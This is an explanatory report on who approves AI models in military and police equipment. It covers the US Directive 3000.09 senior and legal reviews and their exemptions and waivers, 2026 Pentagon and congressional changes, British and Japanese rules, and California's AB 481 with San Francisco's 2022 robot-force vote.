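# Who approves AI in military and security hardware, and how the approval processes are designed

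## Who decides at each stage, from AI model to device in use

Armed forces and police use AI models in drones, targeting software, cameras and other equipment. No single authority approves such a system at every stage. One company trains the model, usually another builds it into a device, a government office buys the device, an armed force or police department issues it to its people, and someone in charge decides to use it on a given day. Any of them can refuse, but the effect of a refusal differs greatly from stage to stage, and each party decides knowing only some of the facts.

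Suppose an army wants a small camera drone with an AI model that recognises vehicles, so that it can find enemy trucks. An AI lab, a company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, has to agree to supply the model. An integrator, the company that builds the model into a device and sells the result, has to agree to make the drone. Then the government must agree to buy it, the army to field it, and a commander to send it up. Real programmes don't always follow this order. Often the government announces what it wants first and the integrator then looks for a model, but the five decisions are still separate.

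### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Which rules apply depends on what the system does after its AI model recognises an object such as a truck. For US forces, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individual ones or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks.

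If the drone carries only its camera, it is an unarmed platform and the directive does not apply to it. If it also carries an explosive charge, it is semi-autonomous when an operator picks out one truck on the screen and the model only keeps the drone pointed at that truck during the dive. It is autonomous when the operator sends it over a valley to hit any truck of a certain make, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group. The model could be identical in all three cases, so no one can tell by inspecting the model what kind of weapon it is going into. This is a difficulty for a lab whose rules treat those weapons differently.

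The presence of AI doesn't settle the matter either. Gregory Allen points out that the definitions in the directive's 2012 version never mention machine learning. His commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The Israeli Harpy drone, which is decades old, circles in autonomous mode for up to nine hours until it detects a radar signal that matches its onboard library, then attacks the source.

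Some analysts think the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons draws the line in the wrong place. Suppose a camera drone sends a truck's position to command software, which assigns an armed drone to hit the truck. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that such software selects the target, and they want the definition to cover it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks an update would be enough, but complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The wording may well change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. On September 23, however, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still used the 2023 text in *Winning by the Rules*.

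### What each party sees, and what its refusal does

The lab's management decides whether to supply the model. It mostly decides in advance, through a usage policy that publishes rules on what customers may do with the model. A contractual exception can let a named customer do something the policy otherwise forbids. The lab knows what data it trained the model on and how the model performed in the lab's own tests. It knows only what the customer chooses to disclose about the mission, which may be almost nothing if the mission is classified.

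How much the lab can see of its model's use after supplying it depends on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre and the drone sends it pictures over a network. The data centre's operator can record requests and cut off access, but on a classified government network that operator may not be the lab. In an edge deployment, the model runs on the drone, and the supplier usually cannot see its use or stop it. War favours edge deployment because drones can lose their connection. Bondar and Mande of CSIS describe the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and most drones then drift off course or crash. A drone that has to recognise trucks under jamming therefore needs the model on board.

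A lab that refuses before delivery keeps one model from one customer, who may go to another lab. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises rapid onboarding of advanced models from multiple vendors, which makes any single supplier easier to replace. For a modest task like spotting trucks, an integrator may be able to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer of such a model made a single decision to supply it to everyone when it released the model.

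A US lab has even less say after delivery. Under NSPM-11, vendors may not disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on unless the government approves first, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The lab therefore has to make its main choice before delivery, when it knows least about how the system will be used. Breaking Defense reports that the memo also orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The Council on Foreign Relations and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describe a narrower trigger, repeated restriction or a "pattern of conduct", under which a single refusal might not end a lab's contracts.

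The integrator's management decides whether to build. It knows the camera, the onboard processor, the customer's specification and how the model performs on the finished drone, which the lab may never see. It rarely knows what data a model was trained on if another company trained it, and it does not know the missions. If it refuses to build, a competitor can build a similar drone. It can also make the sale but leave out the mode in which the drone picks its own targets. That choice affects later stages, because under Directive 3000.09 a weapon with this mode counts as autonomous even if it also has a mode in which an operator picks the targets. Integrators also have some control over the command software. Bondar and Mande complain that every drone manufacturer ships its own, such as Anduril's Lattice, and that each works only with that manufacturer's drones.

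A government acquisition office decides whether to buy. It can obtain evidence that nobody would otherwise volunteer by demanding test results and writing requirements into the contract, but it has to ask before it signs. If it refuses to buy, a drone with only one likely customer will probably be discontinued, but a firm with foreign or civilian buyers will carry on.

In the United States, who makes this decision is changing. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Hegseth has since also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027, and to consult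 Congress by the end of 2026 on giving it its own acquisition powers. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the acquisition powers he already has. With such powers, the command would both buy drones and direct their use, decisions that separate organisations have normally made.

Fielding means making the drone available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The leadership of the army, navy or air force normally decides, and senior Pentagon officials must also approve some autonomous weapons. They can examine the finished drone in realistic trials, along with its training course and instructions. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three checks that people often group together as "review". A weapons legal review checks whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, a senior review checks whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy, and testing shows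 what the weapon can do.

A force can refuse to field a drone even after the government has paid for it, but the refusal keeps the drone out of only that force's operations. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. Refusing has also become riskier for officials, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. In November 2026, Hegseth instructed senior officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

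The commander who orders a strike knows the most about the immediate situation but the least about the AI model. Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The commander can see or ask about the road, the weather, nearby civilians and the day's orders, but learns about the model's training data and error rates only if a training course summarizes them. US combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations, must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval. Without senior approval, they may not let their forces turn a semi-autonomous drone into the kind of autonomous one that requires senior review. A commander who declines to use a drone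 prevents only that strike, and another commander may use the same drone the next day.

In a police department, the chief may make all of the last three decisions, which saves time but removes two opportunities for someone else to object.

The split in knowledge can do harm even when everyone is careful. Suppose the lab trained the vehicle model mostly on summer pictures, the army tested the drone in a desert, and a unit flies it over snow, where a farm tractor under a tarpaulin looks much like a military truck. The lab knows about the summer pictures and the commander knows about the snow, but neither has any particular reason to contact the other. Retraining on new pictures might help, but the resulting model would be slightly different from the one the army tested. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to a dataset can shift a model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are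 often hard to detect.

### Customer, use, device and operation

People say that a company or a ministry "approved" a military AI system when they could mean any of four things.

| Object of approval | Question | For the vehicle-spotting drone | Who usually answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Do we deal with this organisation? | May this army have the model at all? | Lab or integrator |
| Use | What may the customer do with it? | Mapping traffic, or choosing trucks to attack? | Lab and government, through policies and the contract |
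| Device | Is this system, in this version, fit to issue? | This airframe, this camera, this version of the model | Armed force, after testing and legal review |
| Operation | Do we use it here and now? | This truck, on this road, this afternoon | Commander |

Approval at one stage does not imply approval at another. A lab can accept an army as a customer without agreeing to its model's use in autonomous attacks, and the army's decision to field a drone does not establish that a particular truck is a lawful target.

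Even people who work with the rules confuse rules about devices with rules about operations. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary. The directive required senior review of certain kinds of weapon, and it expressly exempted some of the counter-drone applications that Pelini thought it forbade. It did not require a person to approve each engagement.

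A contract can deliberately combine approval of a customer with approval of uses. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the supplier, so a lab that signs one approves all those uses when it approves the customer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has moved to require such terms of its vendors, and that Anthropic rejected contract changes removing its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about uses, since Anthropic already had the Pentagon as a customer and was not asking to approve individual strikes. Still, the government's complaint is easy to understand, because a ban on a use rules out every operation of that kind in advance, including some that the lab might not have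 objected to had it known the facts.

A review board, a standing group that examines proposed customers, uses or products, can sit at almost any point in the chain. It needs to know which of the four it is judging and whether it decides or only advises. The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, for instance, advises the officials who conduct senior reviews. Its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, so neither the lab nor the integrator is represented.

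### Who should have the last word

On one view, elected governments should decide how their forces use lawful force, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, while nobody elects the head of an AI lab. The White House frames this as a matter of "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the military should own the software that coordinates drones, partly so that a chief executive cannot take it away. A lab also usually cannot see the mission its refusal would affect.

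The rival view is that a maker should answer for what its product can safely do. The lab knows the training data and has seen the model fail, and a buyer in a hurry may not ask about either. Even a weapon that could be used lawfully may still contain a model too unreliable for the job. Governments reply that they test the finished device themselves, in fairly realistic conditions, which a lab can seldom do.

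Disagreements about reliability are easier to resolve because evidence bears on them. A lab may object to letting a model choose which trucks to attack because the model isn't reliable enough, and better test results might remove that objection. An objection to domestic mass surveillance is mostly about what people ought to do with the model, since it may do that work well. The lab is claiming a say in that question, but knowing the training data gives it no special authority there. The lab's defenders answer that a company needs no special authority to decline business, and the government's side replies that this business is national defence.

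## How armed forces approve AI weapons

A lab or integrator that sells to an armed force needs to know what the buyer will check for itself. The supplier can spend less effort on the kinds of mistakes that the buyer's process reliably catches. But if the process doesn't cover a whole kind of system, the supplier may be the last party to examine that system critically before someone uses it.

The United States publishes its rules, most of them in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The directive bans no type of weapon, but it requires testing, operator training and a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

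### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an exemption covers it, and the exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. An example is a drone that dives on a target its operator has chosen, whether that target is a truck or a person.

The remaining three exemptions cover autonomous weapons that attack only equipment ("materiel" in the directive). The first is for weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. An operator has to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The classic example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The second, added in the 2023 revision, is for supervised weapons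 that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The third is for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer that picks out enemy radars.

An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review whatever its purpose. A drone that hunts vehicles also needs this review if it picks its own targets because, although vehicles are equipment, the drone is used to attack rather than defend.

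The exemption for bases and crewed ships covers weapons that intercept an attempted attack. The one for uncrewed vessels covers weapons used for "defending" them, with no mention of an attack under way. Suppose an armed drone escorts an uncrewed boat and destroys a missile launcher on the shore before it fires. A programme office could argue that this is defence, but it is unclear from the text whether the exemption applies.

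Whether a weapon is exempt from senior review depends largely on its intended use, and in effect the organisation that wants the weapon can decide how to classify it. Under the directive, the Pentagon's acquisition chief must make sure that programmes document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, but the senior reviewers do not have to confirm it. A supplier can ask to see the document, which is probably the quickest way to find out whether anyone senior will examine the weapon.

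Besides unarmed platforms, the directive excludes cyber weapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. This matters to the labs because their general-purpose models may be used for staff work that does not require senior review. For example, the directive does not apply to software that reads surveillance reports and proposes targets to an officer, unless that software is part of a weapon system. If it is part of one and an operator still selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, though the testing and legal requirements still apply.

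### The two approvals

The secretary of the army, navy or air force, the head of Special Operations Command or the director of a defence agency submits the weapon for review. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive requires all three approvals at both stages, so any one official can stop a weapon.

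The first review takes place before formal development, which begins at "Milestone B" in a major programme and after the preliminary design review in other programmes. Engineers will have built and tested a good deal by then, possibly with a lab's model already inside. The second review takes place before fielding. Fielding includes placing prototypes in operational use, so a programme cannot avoid this review by calling its weapon experimental. A weapon that the department develops and then fields needs both reviews, while one that it buys ready-made would presumably need only the second.

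The officials have to verify a list of points at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls, training and doctrine |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator, and its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item, but the general testing standard covers time and area |
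| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failure | The safeguards are in place, and so is a monitoring regime for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
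| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for consistency with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

This list is demanding, and a supplier could reasonably copy it. It covers enemy countermeasures, which labs rarely test, and whether a trained soldier can understand the controls, which a lab can't learn from the model alone.

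The directive sets no maximum error rate, however. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials therefore decide what level is acceptable. The directive lists developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability among the research priorities that the research chief must oversee. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has also lacked a clear definition.

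The officials also don't have to ask whether the lab that trained the model permits this use of it. The lab still has some influence, because the directive requires the weapon's technologies and data sources to be transparent to the relevant personnel and auditable by them. If a lab won't describe its training data, the integrator may struggle to meet that requirement. A lab that cooperates can attach what it knows about the model's weaknesses, which the reviewers would otherwise have little chance of learning.

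### Changes, advice and waivers

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so substantially from the original that the approval no longer covers it. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Officials review the modified version before formal development and again before fielding. For the vehicle-hunting drone, moving from the desert to snow-covered farmland or switching from trucks to boats could require a new review. Turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review, unless an exemption applies.

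The directive doesn't specify how much change counts as substantial or who decides, so much depends on how the first approval described the weapon. A description such as "military trucks in desert terrain" excludes use in snow, while "vehicles" may exclude nothing. A supplier with a view on where its model works should try to get that view into the description before the officials sign.

AI makes this harder because the officials must see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, but must also review it again if its algorithms change substantially. A developer who retrains a model every few weeks will want to treat each version as a small update. After the initial operational tests, the directive requires testing of further changes to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Good tests should catch a bad update, but they may not catch a long series of harmless-looking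 updates that together change the weapon substantially.

The under secretary for policy appoints the chair of the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the senior officials. Its members come from the offices of the acquisition and research chiefs, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer and the director of operational testing, and from several parts of the Joint Staff. The group also advises programme staff, when they ask, on whether their weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up. Staff who are sure their weapon is exempt don't have to consult the group.

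When there is an urgent military need, any official who takes part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to publish it. The waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate requirements to test the weapon, train its operators and complete a legal review. A supplier whose weapon is deployed under a waiver can still ask for the test results and for confirmation that the legal review is complete.

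### A usable procedure or a set of loopholes?

Very little is public about how the process has worked. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports what officials said in 2023, after the directive was revised. In August, one senior expert said the process had started but the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon, and would not say whether that was official policy.

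The zero in 2019 has several possible explanations. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review. Perhaps programmes designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, which may be what the Pentagon wanted. Or programmes may have avoided autonomy because they thought the Pentagon forbade it. Colonel Pelini's misreading of the rules on counter-drone weapons makes that last explanation plausible.

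Critics see loopholes in the directive. It does not cover the CIA, it lets programmes decide which category their own weapons fall into, and its exemption for defending uncrewed vessels has unclear limits. One official can also waive senior review without telling the public. The 2023 revision added an exemption when the Pentagon was planning to buy far more drones. Later that year Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive, launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap drones within two years. Hicks said that Replicator systems were not synonymous with autonomous weapons.

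Defenders of the directive reply that it was meant to help the military build autonomous weapons carefully, not to prohibit them, and that a procedure can only do this if engineers and officers understand it. Missile-defence guns have to fire within seconds, and navies have relied on them for decades. Sending every new one to three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon would take up their time with familiar weapons. The working group would have helped Colonel Pelini. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that handles review requests, described it to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their system needs review.

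The defenders have the stronger case on the exemptions for base and ship defence, which are narrow and cover a well-understood job. On secrecy, the critics are more convincing, because outsiders can't tell whether the process is strict or a formality without knowing how many weapons officials have reviewed, refused, sent back or waived through. The Pentagon could publish those totals without naming any weapon, as it did in 2019 with one of them, which was then zero.

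### What changed in 2026

The directive may soon change. NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for revising it, and that period ended on September 3. No replacement seems to have appeared by late September, so a supplier should confirm which version applies before signing a contract.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put officials under more pressure to approve weapons quickly, though it did not repeal senior review. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the strategy promised an "AI-first" force. It also ordered "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it unacceptable that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Senior review, with its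 working group and two rounds of approvals, is such a committee cycle, so an official who withholds approval now goes against Hegseth's stated wishes. However, Hegseth did not single out senior review, and no public figures show that reviews have become shorter or more lenient.

In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects were weapons or tools that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. GAO asked the officials about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

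Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects out of 300 can't support an estimate for the whole department, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some were at an early stage. The survey was not about senior review, but it does show where the gaps in the formal process might be. An autonomous weapon can't properly pass senior review without a monitoring regime, so an official who answered "don't know" would have had to find out. The tenets have no such checkpoint, and Czyz described them as "a memo" as opposed to a department instruction.

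The office that is supposed to help projects follow the tenets is understaffed. The Pentagon authorised 10 posts for its Responsible AI division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, and GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) dates the office's oversight role to 2022. Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the oversight body's responsibilities and meeting schedules and address the understaffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by October 22.

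The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. The directive relies on this office to set the standards for realistic tests, approve the test plans of the largest programmes, judge whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standard, and decide what data units must collect after fielding. Congress may not approve the cut. If it does, the senior officials could keep signing approvals and suppliers would see the same paperwork, but fewer independent testers would have examined the evidence.

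On September 30, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together, with a nominee for commander due to reach the president by January 7, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, obtaining legal reviews and submitting weapons for senior review, but it does not give these duties to other combatant commands. If the new command buys its own drones, it will have to be added to the directive. Otherwise it could be unclear who must request a review.

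### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

All of this is set by a directive, which a later secretary can rewrite. Congress could make the process harder to undo by putting it into law, as the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

The committee's draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would have codified the existing review process and added criteria for testing. It would also have made "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and it would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of its target selection data and logic. The record-keeping requirement would affect the labs directly, because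 the logic of a large neural network is hard to record in a form that an investigator can use.

The draft would also have created a central incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At present the three officials can learn from another programme's accident only if somebody tells them. The draft would have prohibited the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still have allowed the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have stopped.

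The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so none of this was hostile to autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that Democrats had written, including Senator Mark Kelly's provision on keeping human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) covered in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The committee also wanted a robotic warfare command under a four-star general, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, more than three months before Hegseth announced his own. In a later article, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still pressing Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill.

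On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the defense authorization bill, which it described as the product of its own June bill and the one the House passed in July. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on the deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of the office's annual reports, and another on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes. It also contains standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones.

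No section heading in that bill's titles on procurement and on research and testing mentions senior review, an incident repository or nuclear launch decisions. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the Senate's provisions, because they could be in any of the bill's many other titles. For now, a supplier should treat the June draft as what one committee wanted. Codified review and the incident repository will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the bill the president signs.

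### Weapons legal review

Legal review is used in many more countries than senior review and covers nearly all weapons instead of a few. Its treaty basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires these reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether newly purchased or modified.

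Government lawyers usually begin by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target. The first two questions are easy to answer for the vehicle-hunting drone, since no treaty bans it and its explosive charge is an ordinary one. The answer to the third depends on the model. If the drone often mistakes farm tractors for military trucks, the lawyers may conclude that no one could lawfully use it near working farms, although it would be lawful in an empty desert. They can approve it on the condition that it is not used near working farms, but this protects people only if the commander is told about the restriction.

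A legal review of an AI weapon is only as reliable as the test data the lawyers receive, and they may not have the training to question that data. Retraining the model may change the error rate they relied on, which reopens the question of whether the weapon is lawful. A mediocre weapon can pass if it has some lawful use. The lawyers don't examine surveillance or planning software unless the state treats it as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

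Article 36 lets each state decide how to conduct its reviews and does not require it to publish the results. Suppliers often learn little more than that a review took place. They can reasonably ask which version of the model the lawyers considered and what conditions they attached.

### Britain and Japan

Britain is a party to the protocol, and lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its weapons reviews. In November 2024 the ministry published additional rules for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which apply throughout its work, including to uses unrelated to weapons. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how it follows the rules. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and the higher the risk, the more senior the person who must sign to accept it.

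In the United States, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself goes to senior review by default. British project teams instead assess how much harm their system could do. This assessment can identify dangerous software unconnected to any weapon, such as a tool that analyses intelligence about civilians, which the American directive does not cover. But it is easier to understate a risk than to deny that a drone picks its own targets, and the people who estimate the risk usually want the project to go ahead. A supplier to the British ministry should ask what risk level the project received and who signed for it. If the level seems too low given what the supplier knows about its model, it should say so before the contract is signed.

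Japan's Ministry of Defense issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify the equipment as high-risk or low-risk, according to how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. Officials then put high-risk equipment through a legal and policy review, which covers compliance with international and domestic law and whether humans remain involved, followed by a technical review. The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement.

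Japan rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons in advance, whereas the United States would send a proposal for one to three officials for a decision. A Japanese integrator therefore learns before spending much that the defense ministry will not buy such a weapon, and a lab whose usage policy forbids these weapons is unlikely to clash with the ministry over them. The Japanese approach is less flexible, however. If a war made the ministry want such a weapon, it would first have to change its guidelines, while the Pentagon would need only the three officials' approval or a waiver from the deputy secretary.

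## How police and security equipment is approved

Police forces buy much of the same equipment as armies, including camera drones, ground robots and software that recognises people or vehicles, but they more often have to get approval in public. Depending on the place and the device, an elected council, a judge or a privacy regulator may be able to refuse approval. Residents can often read a proposal and object before a council votes. Suppliers can read it too, though they usually can't read proposals for classified military programmes.

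California and several American cities require elected politicians to approve each type of equipment and its uses in advance. The European Union's rule on live face recognition requires a judge or independent authority to decide on each operation.

### California's AB 481

California's AB 481, in force since January 2022, governs what it calls "military equipment", regardless of where police got it. *Government Code Section 7070* defines the term to include remotely piloted drones and ground robots, armoured vehicles, tear gas and some firearms. An unarmed camera drone can therefore need approval.

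Body cameras and face-matching software are not on the list. A council can add equipment that it thinks needs more oversight, but the law also exempts "general equipment" that the federal Defense Logistics Agency does not prohibit or control, and a police force could argue that this exemption covers cameras. To avoid that argument, a council can pass its own ordinance, which the law expressly permits.

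Before a force acquires listed equipment or applies for a grant to pay for it, its governing body must pass an ordinance adopting a use policy. A city police department's governing body is normally the city council, and a sheriff's is the county board of supervisors. A force also needs approval to borrow equipment, accept it as a gift, or work with another force that uses its own equipment in the city. The policy must state what each type of equipment can do, what it costs, what officers may use it for and what training they need. It must also explain who checks compliance and how residents can complain. The force posts the draft online at least 30 days before any hearing, and the governing body debates it in open session.

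The council may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety and civil rights. It must also find that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective and that the police followed the previous policy or have corrected their violations. Each year the police report how they used the equipment, along with complaints, violations and costs, and hold a public meeting. The council then votes on renewal. If a type of equipment no longer meets these conditions, the council must withdraw approval or change the policy.

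AB 481 has no emergency exception, so a police force has to get even the rarest uses of its equipment approved in advance, which gives it a reason to ask for broad wording. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against militarised policing, complains in *Stopping killer police robots and militarization* that some agencies proposed policies with no limits on how officers deploy their weapons. State agencies such as the California Highway Patrol don't need a vote. They write a policy, publish it and send it to the governor.

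Suppliers influence these votes, perhaps without knowing it. Every policy must include the manufacturer's product description, and the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) has a sample form with instructions for police to copy and paste it. Under "capabilities", police may refer back to that description. Councillors voting on a drone that tracks people automatically might therefore have only sales copy to judge it by. An integrator that knows its tracker works badly at night should say so in the description, which may be the only technical text the council reads.

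### San Francisco's robots

The best-known decision under AB 481 came in San Francisco in late 2022. The police had owned ground robots for years, mostly for bomb disposal, and now had to submit a policy for them. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, whose committee handled the draft, added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with wording that allowed deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and the danger outweighed any other option. They had in mind a situation where a human operator, rather than an AI model, would choose the target and drive a robot with an explosive charge up to a gunman, as police in Dallas did in 2016.

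On November 29 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy 8 to 3 after adding an amendment that left the decision to a few senior officers. Supporters said the police needed the option for a mass shooting and would almost never use it. Opponents thought the policy would make killing easier and that poor and minority neighbourhoods would bear the risk.

Ordinances in San Francisco need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. In the week between the two votes, protesters gathered at City Hall, the story received international news coverage, and Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown uncomfortable with his yes vote. On December 6 the board reversed itself, prohibiting the use of robots for deadly force for the time being and sending the question back to committee, while the rest of the policy went ahead.

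The police had written the crucial sentence themselves, and few residents had noticed it before the first vote. The second vote delayed the final decision by a week but gave people time to react. Without that context, the reversal could look like panic, because no new technical evidence had turned up in that week. A company's review board could also leave a short gap between a provisional decision and a final one.

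### Votes before purchase

Local surveillance ordinances cover much of what AB 481 leaves out, such as fixed cameras, licence-plate readers and analysis software. Santa Clara County in California passed an early one in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, among others, have similar laws. Typically, the department that wants the technology writes an impact report and a use policy, the city publishes both, and the council votes before the department signs a contract or puts existing technology to a new use. Oakland first sends proposals to a Privacy Advisory Commission made up of residents, which questions the police and recommends changes. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city departments from using face recognition. New York City's 2020 law is weaker because it requires the police to publish their policies but doesn't give the council a vote on them.

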